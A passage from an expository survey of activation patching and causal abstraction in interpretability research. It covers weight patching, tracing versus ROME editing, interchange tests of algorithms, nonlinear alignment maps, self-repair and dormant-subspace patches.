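The experiment's design may also explain part of the contrast between heads and neurons. Sun and colleagues replace all of a neuron's weights but only a head's query and output matrices, because in many models several heads share the same key and value matrices. A head could therefore receive a low score if training mainly changed what it copies.

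Exact weight patching is slow for neurons because each neuron needs its own runs. In the 13-billion-parameter model, it took about 1.77 million seconds, or 20 days. A gradient estimate like the one in attribution patching took 28 seconds, but its top 1,000 neurons included only 49% of the exact top 1,000. In the 3-billion-parameter model, they included 80%.

Weight Patching requires two models with the same architecture and locates what differs between them, so a component that is essential to following instructions but did not change in training scores zero. The main results cover only six tasks from a larger set, because the directions for the others were too weak to use. Recovery along one direction at one location also does not show that the model follows the instruction, so Sun and colleagues ran a more direct test. They installed the top 5% of components in the base model and checked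 the text it wrote. This restored a substantial part of the ability, and the components found by weight patching did better than those found by activation patching.

### A state that first harms and later helps

Patching the same state can have opposite effects at different points in training. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, followed Pythia models, whose developers released 154 training checkpoints. They used the indirect object identification task and measured the logit of the correct name minus that of the repeated name.

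Early in training, these models get worse at the task before they get better. Pythia 160M does worst at step 2,000, when it gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in only 31.7% of cases, even though it is still getting better at predicting text in general. By the final step, 143,000, it does so in almost all cases.

Dahiya and Blondin patched the state at the second mention of the repeated name in layers 3 to 5. They took the replacement from a prompt with a new name in that position, such as "Alice" instead of the second "John". As a control, they used random vectors of the same length as the states they replaced.

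| Logit difference | Low point | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | −0.753 | +3.790 |
| States from the matching prompt | +0.200 | −0.333 |
| Random vectors | +0.167 | −0.336 |

Patching this token improves the early model's performance and harms the final model's. Random vectors have almost exactly the same effect, so it comes from destroying the original state, not from inserting information about Alice. The experiment therefore supports only the claim that the original state contains something that harms the early model's performance but that the final model depends on. The first two rows alone could have suggested that the inserted state gives later layers the information that no name occurs twice.

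In the random control, random vectors at the first mention of the repeated name helped at both points in training, and random vectors at the other name harmed at both. The effect changed sign only at the second mention of the repeated name. The effect of the matched patch reversed in the same way in Pythia models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters.

The patch covers a band of three layers, but the width matters only when the replacement is a random vector. The matching prompt is identical up to the second mention, so the earlier tokens have the same states in both runs. Overwriting the state after layer 3 therefore makes layers 4 and 5 produce the matching prompt's states at that token, and overwriting those as well changes nothing. If a random vector were inserted only after layer 3, the next two layers could read the earlier names and rebuild part of what it had removed. Inserting new vectors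 after layers 4 and 5 prevents this within the band. The width of the band matters more when patches replace contributions instead of states. Zhang and Nanda found that patching several adjacent layers together gives a more pronounced peak than patching one.

Dahiya and Blondin also patched other layers in a separately trained 160M model at step 2,000. Patching layers 0–2, 3–5 or 6–8 raised the logit difference by 0.39 to 0.45, and patching the last three layers raised it by 0.13. The early effect is therefore not specific to layers 3–5.

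### Giving an early model one mature head

Both the states and the weights change between the low point and the end of training, so either could be responsible for the reversal. To isolate the effect of the weights, Dahiya and Blondin took the attention head whose removal most harmed the final model. In the final Pythia 160M, this head lowers the score of the repeated name, and 93% of its attention at the last token goes to the name's second mention. At the low point, less than 1% does.

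They copied the head's final query, key, value and output weights into the early model and changed nothing else. The table shows the logit difference and how much of the gap to the final model the transplant closed:

| Model | Before | After | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | −0.753 | +0.849 | 35.3% |
| Pythia 410M | −0.702 | +1.876 | 67.9% |
| Pythia 1B | −0.543 | +0.984 | 40.5% |

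Transplanting eight randomly chosen heads closed −4.7%, 10.7% and 5.9% of the gap, so the benefit of mature weights depends on which heads receive them. Multiplying the early head's own output by 16 did not help much either, leaving Pythia 160M right in only 36.3% of cases. The head therefore needs to compute something different from its early output.

They also inserted the head's output from the final model into the early model, without the head's weights. This raised the logit difference by 0.583 in Pythia 160M and 0.752 in Pythia 410M, which is 36% and 29% of the gain from the transplant. Inserting a control head's output of similar length had almost no effect in the smaller model and lowered the logit difference in the larger one. The transplanted head computes its output from the early model's own states, and that output is more useful there than the one it produced in the final model.

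The shares in the table are effects of changing weights in an early model, so they don't measure the head's general importance. Replacing the head's output with an average in the final 160M model lowered the logit difference by 2.659, or 59% of the same gap. The other components have also changed by then, and some of them work with this head. In Pythia 410M, adding the mature weights of eight heads that promote the right name raised the share from 67.9% to 88.1%.

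### Does tracing show which weights to edit?

An older dispute concerns whether state patches can locate the weights that store a fact. In 2022, Meng and colleagues traced facts to middle-layer MLPs at the end of the subject, then edited one of those MLPs to test the idea. Their method, ROME (rank-one model editing), treats the MLP's second matrix $W$ as a memory. The neurons' outputs form a key $k$, and the matrix converts it into a value $Wk$, which the MLP adds to the state. To make the Space Needle's key $k_*$ produce a value $v_*$ that leads to a different city, ROME sets

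$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top} k_*}$$

where $C$ records how keys vary in ordinary text. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The correction is a column multiplied by a row, which is what "rank one" means, and it has little effect on keys that are unrelated to $k_*$ in ordinary text. A state patch changes one run, whereas this edit applies to every later prompt.

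The edits worked well, and Meng and colleagues took this as support for the tracing. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues pointed out that Meng's group had compared averages over many facts. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, editing a given layer should work best for the facts with strong tracing effects at that layer. Hase's group tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knows, restoring five layers of MLP contributions at a time. For many of the facts, the tracing effect peaked outside the layers that researchers normally edit.

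At layer 6, the usual layer to edit with ROME in this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. The two together explained 94.8%.

ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. Scores this high leave little variation between facts for any measure to predict, and much of the 94.7% probably reflects the failures at the last layer. But the high scores don't explain the whole result, because Hase and colleagues obtained similar results with other editing methods, models and measures of success, including how well an edit carries over to rephrased prompts.

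Tracing may not find where a model stores facts. Even if it does, a successful edit at layer 6 doesn't confirm that the fact was stored there, because edits also succeed at layers with weak tracing effects.

The other reading is that tracing measures a state effect, by restoring a state in a damaged run with the old weights, while editing measures a weight effect, by changing the weights on an intact prompt. An edit can also leave the stored fact in place and just add something that later layers will turn into the new answer, which it can do at many depths. In the toy network, raising the attention weight in either layer raises the output on the source input, whichever layer supplied more of it before.

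Hase and colleagues tested the second reading by making the editing task more like tracing. In this version, called Fact Forcing, the edit must make the model give the *true* answer when noise is added to the subject. Edit success was then related to the tracing effects, as expected if the mismatch between the tasks were part of the problem, but the choice of layer still predicted success far better. They consider tracing a reasonable way to study how models hold facts, but not a guide to which layer to edit. The second reading fits the evidence better, and under it tracing supports a claim about states, not about the weights that store a fact.

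### Changing the weights at one token

An editing method can force a fact into a layer that ordinary training might not have used. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) avoided this by fine-tuning four models on new facts, mostly about invented films and their casts, and locating the changes that training had made. They ran the original model but switched to the fine-tuned weights at chosen tokens. An ordinary model uses the same weights for every token, but mixing them allows the kind of comparison that a state patch makes, without overwriting any state. They argue that activation patching is weak for this purpose because overwriting a state discards what earlier layers had gathered and makes it hard to tell a component that retrieves a fact from one that passes it on.

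When a prompt named one actor and asked for a co-star, using the new weights only at the actor's name and the last token nearly restored the fine-tuned model's accuracy. Using them everywhere except those two places left accuracy near zero. An answer counted as correct if it was among the five most probable tokens.

The two places correspond to two of the four cases in the two-by-two comparison. The last token reads new states with old weights when only the name gets new weights, and old states with new weights when only the last token gets them. For some models and sentences, either change was enough to produce many of the right answers, so the two routes could partly replace each other. In other cases, the model needed both. At the last token, retrieval relied on attention that had learned the form of the task and on final-layer MLPs that had learned the particular facts.

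GPT-2 XL, the model that Meng and colleagues traced, still did fairly well with old weights at the last token and new ones everywhere else, while the other three models fell to almost zero. This is consistent with the 2022 account, in which the model recalls a fact at the subject and later layers only copy it. The other models needed the new weights at the end of the prompt, and a search limited to the subject would have missed this. However, these were new facts learned from a few fixed sentence patterns, and models may store what they learned in their original training differently.

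## Testing which algorithm a network runs

Researchers can also use patching to test whether a network runs a particular algorithm, written as a short list of variables with a rule for computing each one. They match each variable to a state, or to part of one. Then they set a variable in the algorithm to its value on the source input and patch the matching state in the network with its value from the source run. If the network runs the algorithm, the two outputs agree. This test is stricter than a recovery score because the patched network must give one particular output, often one that neither unpatched run gives. A patch that merely damages the computation is unlikely to produce that output.

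### Adding three numbers

In 2021, Geiger and colleagues explained the test with a network that adds three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$. The candidate algorithm computes $P = x + y$ and then $P + z$, and the hypothesis is that a certain state holds $P$. For the destination input 1, 2, 3, the answer is 6. If the hypothesis is right, copying that state from a run on the source input 4, 5, 6 changes $P$ to 9, so the patched network should answer $9 + 3 = 12$.

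That pair of inputs is a poor test, however. Every source number is 3 higher than its counterpart, so any state that holds the sum of two inputs gives 12. A source of 2, 4, 7 separates the possibilities:

| What later layers take from the state | Source 4, 5, 6 | Source 2, 4, 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 6 |
| $x$ | 9 | 7 |
| $x + y$ | 12 | 9 |
| $x + z$ | 12 | 11 |
| $y + z$ | 12 | 12 |
| $x + y + z$ | 15 | 13 |

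A state that holds $x$ and $y$ separately, for later layers to add, would also pass the test for $x + y$. So even a perfect match shows that the later layers use the state as if it held the sum, but not that the addition has already happened.

If the outputs match for every pair of inputs and every variable, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. In general terms, let $\tau$ translate the network's values into the algorithm's, and let $\omega$ translate each intervention on the network into one on the algorithm. Then for every intervention $i$ that has a translation,

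$$\tau\big(\text{network after } i\big) = \text{algorithm after } \omega(i)$$

Intervening and then translating gives the same result as translating and then intervening.

Real networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report interchange accuracy, the share of swaps for which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. Guessing scores 50% on a yes-or-no task. Swaps also inflate the score when the predicted output is the same as the output without the swap, because a patch with no effect then counts as a success.

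*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) ran the three-number test on GPT-2 small, using numbers from 1 to 10 and swapping a 256-dimensional part of the state. From layer 5 to layer 11, the algorithms that start with $x+y$, $y+z$ or $x+z$ all had intermediate accuracy. The paper suggests that the network moves gradually, not in discrete steps, from separate numbers to a total. The network could also produce the same scores by adding the numbers in different orders for different inputs, and an average over inputs would hide those differences.

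### Two accounts of translation

The most useful patch is one that would produce different results under rival algorithms. Dumas, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Llamas Process Multilingual Text?*, looked for such a patch in Llama-2-7B. Their source prompt asks for a word to be translated from German into Italian, and their destination prompt asks for a different word to be translated from French into Chinese. If the source word means "book" and the destination word means "lemon", patching the last token's state in layers 0 to 11 leaves the answer as "lemon" in Chinese. From layer 12 the answer is "lemon" in Italian, and from about layer 17 it is "book" in Italian. The output language therefore reaches the last token before the concept does.

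Two explanations fit this result. The model may represent concepts and language separately, or it may represent only language-bound concepts, such as "the German word for book", and translate between particular pairs of languages. Both correctly predict that patching the states at the word to be translated will give "book" in Chinese.

Dumas and colleagues then inserted the average of that word's states from several prompts in different languages. The average should preserve the concept if the model represents it separately from language, and blur it if the two are entangled. The probability of the right Chinese word stayed high and even rose. Averaging over different prompts in one pair of languages did not raise it. The result counts against strict entanglement, but a model whose states for "book" in five languages are merely close together could produce the same result. Four other models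 behaved the same way, and all the tests used simple translation prompts.

### Four ways to track a shuffle

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, compared four algorithms on one task. Each input token is a permutation, which is an instruction for rearranging three or five objects, and the model has to give the arrangement after every instruction. They trained models on sequences of 100 permutations, mostly starting from the pretrained 12-layer Pythia-160M.

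The algorithms differ in how they combine the permutations:

- The sequential algorithm applies one more permutation in each layer.
- The parallel algorithm combines them all within a fixed number of layers, however long the sequence. Li and colleagues consider it only for three objects.
- The associative algorithm combines neighbours in pairs, then pairs of pairs, so each layer doubles the stretch that a state covers.
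- The parity-associative algorithm first works out whether the whole sequence amounts to an odd or even number of two-object swaps, which needs only counting. It then finds the rest of the answer associatively.

To tell them apart, Li and colleagues used pairs of sequences that differ only in the first permutation. At each layer, they copied clean states into the corrupted run for every token up to a chosen position, and asked how long this prefix had to be to restore the clean answer. The prefix must reach the token from which later layers will next take the information about the first permutation. For eight permutations, the idealised algorithms require these lengths:

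| Patch after layer | Sequential | Parallel, finishing in layer 2 | Associative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 8 |

On a map of layers and tokens, the boundary of the effective patches is a straight diagonal for the sequential algorithm, an L shape for the parallel one and an exponential curve for the associative one. In the associative case, token 4 holds the product of the first four permutations after layer 2, and token 8 receives that product from token 4 in layer 3.

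For the parity-associative algorithm, the map depends on whether the first permutations in the two sequences have the same parity. If they do, the map looks like the associative algorithm's. If they don't, the last token has the wrong parity from an early layer on, and only a patch that covers the whole sequence can correct it. Averaged over both kinds of pair, the map has a region of about half recovery, where the model gets everything right except the parity.

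Each trained model showed either the associative pattern or the parity-associative pattern. Models that differed only in the order of their training data could show different patterns. Pretrained Pythia models tended towards the associative algorithm, Pythia models trained from scratch tended towards the parity-associative one, and GPT-2 models split about evenly.

The sequential algorithm would need about 99 layers to process 100 permutations, so it could be ruled out at full length without patching. The informative patching results are the absence of the parallel pattern for three objects and the split between the other two patterns, parity-type and associative. Attention supports that split. In a parity-type model, one early head attended more to odd permutations than to even ones at 90.1% of the sequence lengths tested, compared with at most 5.9% for any head in an associative model.

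Li and colleagues call the patterns necessary but not sufficient evidence for an algorithm. A prefix patch shows how far the relevant information has travelled, but not its form. A network that passed along the separate permutations in doubling jumps and multiplied them only at the end would produce the same curve. We could test the content of the state at token 4 more directly by replacing only that state with one from another sequence and checking whether the result is the exact arrangement the algorithm predicts.

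### Moving a state between passes

In a standard transformer, moving a state to another layer means that different weights process it. A looped transformer applies the same layers repeatedly, so a researcher can take a state from one pass through them and insert it in another, and the same weights will process it.

In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) studied two kinds of three-layer looped transformer. Each input names a starting entity and a list of relations, and the model has to follow the relations one by one to a final entity. Training inputs listed at most 11 relations. Liang et al. proposed that in the first kind, which adds the input to the states again before every pass, the answer token holds the current entity and each pass applies the next relation to it.

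One test of whether the answer token's state carries the entity replaced that state with the one from another example at the same pass. If it does, the model should then apply the original example's next relation to the other example's entity. The model did so in 100% of cases at the fifth relation and 95.2% at the fourteenth, which is beyond the training range. These percentages include only cases where this prediction differed from the ordinary answer.

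The experiment on how the model chooses a relation moved states between passes of a single example. At the pass that normally applies relation 6, restoring relation 5's token to its state from one pass earlier made the model apply relation 5 again in all 58 cases. Giving relation 6's token its own state from a later pass instead made the model skip to relation 7, also in all 58 cases. The model skipped only one relation whether the state came from one pass later or four. The state therefore seems to mark the relation as used, without recording how many passes have gone by. At relation 14, the first patch worked in 54 of 59 cases and the second in 54 of 58.

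Liang and colleagues warn that swapping a whole state can transfer several properties at once, including its content, its readiness for use and other context. This matters in the second kind of model, which receives the input only once and moves the current entity along the relation tokens over successive passes. Transplanting a newly computed entity gave a score of 0.650 for the correct next entity. The score fell to 0.038 when the same entity was transplanted after further passes, although the model's own output matrix still decoded the entity correctly from the old state 96.9% of the time. Adding one fixed vector, estimated from the difference between new and old states, raised the score to 0.698.

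A state may hold the variable in a form that the next step can't use, so a failed swap doesn't prove that the variable is absent. Even when a swap succeeds, something besides the variable may have contributed to the effect. The added vector provides a second test because it changes the state's readiness without changing the entity.

### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

Some models reason in a series of vectors that they never turn into words. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained small models with a method called CODI, which teaches a model to replace a written chain of thought with six such vectors. The task starts from $s_1 = x_1$ and repeats the step

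$$s_t = s_{t-1}\,x_t + 1 \pmod{50}$$

With inputs 3, 4 and 5, the intermediate value is $3 \times 4 + 1 = 13$, and the answer is $13 \times 5 + 1 = 66$, which is 16 modulo 50.

If the model computes the intermediate value in its reasoning vectors, clean states there should repair a run in which $x_2$ is wrong. They need not repair one in which $x_3$ is wrong, because $x_3$ enters only at the last step. The patches agreed with this:

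| Location of the patch | Accuracy restored, $x_2$ wrong | Accuracy restored, $x_3$ wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Marker that opens the reasoning | up to 100% | – |
| First reasoning vector | about 80% | 0% |
| Second reasoning vector | about 70% in earlier layers | 0% |
| Later reasoning vectors | 0% | 0% |
| Marker before the answer | – | up to 100% |

So the model sends $x_3$ almost directly to the answer and combines it there with the intermediate value. Linear probes found the intermediate value in all six vectors. When Liang and Pan blocked the answer's attention to all but one of these positions, any one of the first four vectors was enough for most of the accuracy. Vectors three and four can therefore contribute, even though restoring either one alone had zero effect, because the other vectors still held the corrupted value.

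Even in problems with four or more steps, only the last one or two intermediate values were readable. With the prime modulus 41, even those could not be read, and accuracy dropped.

Liang and Pan explain the difference by how much information each step preserves. Multiplying by 10 modulo 50 maps the 50 possible values to only five, so the answer no longer depends on much of the earlier input. Multiplication by any nonzero number modulo a prime can be undone, and the answer continues to depend on every input. They found the same contrast in a task without arithmetic, where they could choose how many steps lose information. When a task permits a shortcut, a correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the network runs the step-by-step algorithm. A test of that algorithm needs inputs on which the shortcut fails.

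### Features of the states or of the model

A broader objection to studying a network through its states alone is that the states reflect patterns in the data, including patterns that no later layer uses. If two quantities are always related in the training texts, the states will show the relation even if the model treats the quantities as independent. States also don't show how later layers divide the information. An analysis that looks for the most compact description might list "German book" and "French book" as separate features, while the later layers use language and concept separately. On this view, such an analysis finds features of the activations rather than of the model.

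Patching partly avoids the objection because it runs the later layers. If those layers don't use a pattern, changing it should not affect the output. The averaging test in Llama-2 addressed the second problem too, since its result depended on how the later layers used the states.

But the objection still applies to the choice of what to patch. Swapping a whole state transfers both the language and the concept, so it succeeds however the later layers separate them. If a researcher picks a direction by analysing states in isolation, and patching along it has an effect, this shows only that the direction overlaps with something the model uses, not that the model uses exactly that direction. Patching only part of a state also introduces errors.

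### Can any algorithm fit any network?

A variable may be spread over many numbers in a state. Researchers therefore often recode the state with a reversible function $\phi$, called an alignment map, before they swap part of it:

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\text{part of } \phi(\tilde h) \text{ that holds the variable},\ \text{the rest of } \phi(h)\big)$$

Here $\tilde h$ is the source state and $h$ is the destination state. Distributed alignment search, the usual method, restricts $\phi$ to rotations or similar linear maps and trains it to make the network's outputs match the algorithm's. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require $\phi$ to be linear. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that an abstraction carries over to any reversible recoding of the network's variables.

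Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under a few conditions, the test is uninformative without such a restriction. If $\phi$ can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it. The main conditions are that different inputs always give different states, and that at every layer some state leads to each possible output. The algorithm's variables must also fit the order in which the network computes its layers.

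In the three-number example, suppose the network adds $y$ and $z$ first, but the candidate algorithm starts with $x + y$. For the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 2, 4, 7, the algorithm predicts 9 after the swap. Because each state identifies its input, the alignment map $\phi$ can compute $x + y$ and store it in the part to be swapped. The mixed code after the swap matches no real input, so $\phi^{-1}$ can turn it into any state from which the later layers produce 9. The network then passes the test, even though only the alignment map computed $x + y$.

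The problem also arises in practice. Sutter and colleagues fitted maps to Pythia models on the indirect-object task. The candidate algorithm had one variable, which recorded the order of the names. With a flexible nonlinear map, interchange accuracy was close to 100% even in models with random weights. It was also high in fully trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which can't do the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer nonlinear map fitted almost perfectly throughout training, though the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. Linear maps fitted almost perfectly only when the model was fully trained.

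One reply is to test the map on cases it can't have memorised. The proof guarantees that a suitable map exists, but a map learned from some inputs may not work on others. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, interchange accuracy was low. Testing on new sentences with familiar names had not exposed this problem, so the test inputs have to differ from the training inputs in whatever the map could have memorised.

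Another reply is to limit which maps are allowed. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define running an algorithm relative to a class of permitted maps. They compare the problem to Hilary Putnam and John Searle's argument that, under loose enough rules, almost any physical object runs any program. Geiger and his coauthors think the choice of maps should depend on what the explanation is for, and they stress generalisation and prediction. One of their examples is a network that judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, "same" or "different". No grouping of its individual neurons matched the obvious algorithm, but a rotation was enough to reveal it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) is stricter still and allows only linear maps that can't lengthen a vector, so they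 can't amplify a faint signal.

Limiting the maps assumes something about how networks store information, and that assumption can be wrong. Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable in a pretrained large language model that requires a nonlinear map, but they cite small recurrent networks that store symbols nonlinearly. If a linear map fails, the network may not run the proposed algorithm, or the map may be too simple.

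The permutation study and the state swaps in looped transformers avoid this dispute because they copy whole states and fit no map. They can therefore test only variables carried by a whole state or a group of states. For finer variables, even linear maps need a control. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, interchange accuracy with linear maps was sometimes higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that the maps had learned some of the task themselves. Fitting the same kind of map to a network with random weights shows how much of the score does not depend on the network's training.

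## How a patch misleads and how to detect it

An overly flexible alignment map can make a patch succeed in a network that does not run the proposed algorithm. Simpler patches can also mislead, because later components can hide a patch's effect, a patch can act through a route the model does not normally use, and a patch with no effect may have been too narrow.

### When later components make up for a loss

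When a patch disrupts a component, later components may partly make up for it, so the output changes by less than the component's own contribution. Researchers call this self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) illustrates one form with two components. An early one adds $x$ to a token's logit, and a later one responds by subtracting $0.7x$. Zeroing the early component's output also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$.

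Comparing a component's direct effect with its total effect reveals self-repair. The direct effect is the change the component's contribution makes to the logits through the residual stream alone, with every other contribution frozen. The total effect, which an ordinary patch measures, also includes all later responses. In the example, the direct effect is $x$ and the total effect is $0.3x$. Without self-repair, the total effect might be larger than the direct effect, because later components that rely on the missing contribution should also do worse.

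McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the opposite for most prompts and layers in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. Using 1,209 prompts about facts, they replaced one layer's output at a time with its output on other prompts. After they disrupted an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the top token's logit, and late MLPs, which normally lower that logit, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Earlier work had suggested that backup heads arise from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. This model was trained without dropout, so its self-repair must have another cause.

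Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, account for self-repair exactly. On the indirect-object task, they zeroed the heads that copy the right name to the output and split the result into

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

Here $D$ is the direct contribution lost and $H$ is the fall in the logit difference. $R$ comes from "copy-suppression" heads, which normally lower the score of the name the model is about to predict and now lower it less. $B$ is the net change in the contributions of all other heads and MLPs, and $N$ comes from the final normalisation, which rescales what remains. With ten heads zeroed in GPT-2 XL, the repair was 0.97 logits, including 0.32 from $R$ and 0.51 from $B$.

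The amount of repair depends strongly on the model. The table compares the smallest and largest of six Pythia models after the same direct loss:

| Logits | Pythia 410M | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution lost | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repaired | about 0.55 | about 0.12 |
| Fall in the logit difference | about −0.05 | about 0.38 |

The output alone would make these heads seem useless in the smaller model. This is partly because the smaller model's copy-suppression heads normally subtract about 1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 in the larger model, so there is more suppression to release. Changes other than zeroing can also trigger this effect. When Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of ten such heads in Pythia 410M very coarsely, the heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54.

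$B$ is a net figure, so a small value could mean either that few components compensate or that other components, having lost their input, cancel the compensation. The trend with size also comes from a single task, although OPT models show it too. On factual prompts, the Chinchilla model restored far more than expected from this trend for a model of its size. There is therefore no standard factor to correct for self-repair.

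### Backup or constant opposition?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that later components oppose the signal all the time, and that removing the signal only releases this opposition. The term "repair" suggests instead that these components react to damage. The researchers asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true, pairing each true statement with a false one. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers set these neurons to a series of values, using a dose $\lambda$ that is 1 at the normal value, −1 at the value from the paired statement and 0 halfway between them.

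A backup that switches on only after a failure should do nothing at first and then jump. Instead, the contribution $E$ of most later directions followed a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

The slope $\gamma$ was clearly different from zero for 68 of 81 later directions. It was negative for 52, meaning that these directions counteract the signal, and positive for 16. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at doses in between, with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model.

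The ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold elsewhere, since the evidence covers one main task and the directions were chosen because their weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads tested followed the law, and all seven opposed the signal. Ahmad and colleagues therefore have good evidence that constant opposition is common, but not that it explains all self-repair.

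The distinction affects what a small total effect means. If a later component always cancels 70% of a signal, $0.3x$ correctly describes how much the output depends on the early component. If a backup takes over only after the damage, the patch understates what the original component did in normal runs. Repeating the patch at several strengths can help distinguish these cases.

Freezing shows which components compensate. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) defines the repair by a head $u$, after the removal of a set of heads $S$, as

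$$\text{repair}(u \mid S) = m(S \text{ removed}) - m(S \text{ removed},\, u \text{ frozen})$$

where $m$ measures the behaviour. If freezing $u$ makes the damage worse, $u$ was compensating for part of it. Freezing heads that hardly responded to the damage provides a control. Gupta and colleagues used both tests and found that the selected backup responses protected the output at every model size.

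### A direction that opens a dormant route

Self-repair makes an effect look too small, but patching a single direction of a vector can create an effect that copying the whole vector would not have. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) uses two dimensions to explain how this happens.

Suppose a vector contains two numbers, $(a, b)$. Later layers ignore $a$, which is −1 in the source run and 1 in the destination run. They respond to $b$, but $b$ is 0 in both runs. The number $a$ is *disconnected* and $b$ is *dormant*. As in the vision-transformer experiment, a patch along one direction copies only the part of the difference that lies along it. The difference between the two vectors is $(-2, 0)$, and its part along the diagonal direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ is $(-1, -1)$, so the patch turns $(1, 0)$ into $(0, -1)$:

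| What the patch replaces | Result | Value of $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0) | 0 |
| $a$ | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| $b$ | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Both numbers | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The diagonal direction | (0, −1) | −1 |

Only the diagonal patch affects later layers. It takes the difference in $a$ between the runs and transfers part of it to $b$, although $b$ never varies in normal runs.

Such a patch can even produce exactly the right answer. In a second example, a network turns an input $x$ into three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs the third minus twice the second, which is again $x$. For a destination input of 1, the hidden values are $(1, 0, 1)$. Patching from a source input of 5 along the direction $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ gives $(3, -2, 1)$, and the output is $1 + 4 = 5$. This matches the source run, but the patch did not change the third value, and normally only that value carries $x$ to the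 output.

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction that carries which of the two names comes first. They did this once for the neurons of the layer-8 MLP and once for the state after layer 8, both at the last token. An MLP in this model has four times as many neurons as a state has numbers, so its output matrix maps many patterns of neuron activity to zero. These patterns are disconnected. The table shows how much of the logit difference each patch removed, where more than 100% means that the average preference reversed:

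| What the patch replaces | Layer-8 MLP | State after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole vector | −8% | 123.6% |

The direction in the state behaved as a real carrier of the information should. The direction in the MLP lost most of its effect when the researchers removed the part of it that cannot affect the output by itself, and replacing the whole MLP vector had a small opposite effect. The MLP's output normally varied little with the order of the names, but it varied much more after the patch. As a control, the researchers also replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and found a direction with an even stronger effect.

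This problem is probably common wherever two components communicate through the residual stream and an unrelated MLP lies between them. The MLP receives the information, so one pattern of its neuron activity reflects that information, and a different pattern can produce almost any output. A direction that combines the two patterns looks as though it carries the information.

They found the same signs for facts in GPT-2 XL. They also proved that every such patch has a matching rank-one edit of the MLP's weights that gives the same MLP output at the patched token. This could explain why Hase and colleagues found that edits succeed at layers with weak tracing effects, since an edit can open a dormant route in an MLP that never stored the fact.

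### The reply and what remains in dispute

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. (Geiger is also an author of the Makelov paper.) Their main objection is that sound directions also fail the test. The third value is the real carrier in the three-value network. But if we remove the disconnected part of its direction, which the output ignores, patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, only 20% of the effect. A large drop after removing the disconnected part therefore doesn't prove that a direction is spurious.

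They also consider the evidence from GPT-2 small too weak, because the MLP patch reversed the model's choice in only 4.2% of cases, which they read as finding nothing. They point out that a patch can remove half of a logit difference without changing the answer, for instance by lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. In this experiment, however, the average difference was about 3.3 logits, so removing nearly half of it is a substantial change. Makelov and colleagues add that several heads write and read this signal, so one component could hardly reverse many choices by itself.

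The objection to the factual experiments is stronger. Each direction was fitted to one pair of facts and tested on the same pair. Wu and colleagues note that such a direction only has to make the model return the source answer, and doubt it would work for other facts. The experiments therefore can't show that the direction represents facts in general, and the patch could still have acted through a dormant route.

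The two groups agree on the algebra and most of the findings. In the reply's replication, a direction in the state after layer 8 had an interchange accuracy of about 70%, and the MLP again reached only 4%. Both groups expect such combined directions to be common, but they disagree about whether these directions are errors or facts about the network's geometry. For a claim about how the model normally works, treating them as errors is more useful, because the MLP does not normally carry the order of the names. The result of removing the disconnected part is then best treated as one warning sign, alongside whole-vector patches and tests on new prompts. Makelov and colleagues also recommend searching for directions in the residual stream instead of inside an MLP, since no connection bypasses the stream.

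### States that no prompt produces

A dormant direction has an effect because the patch gives it a value it never has in normal runs. This raises the question of whether patches must use only states that some prompt could produce.

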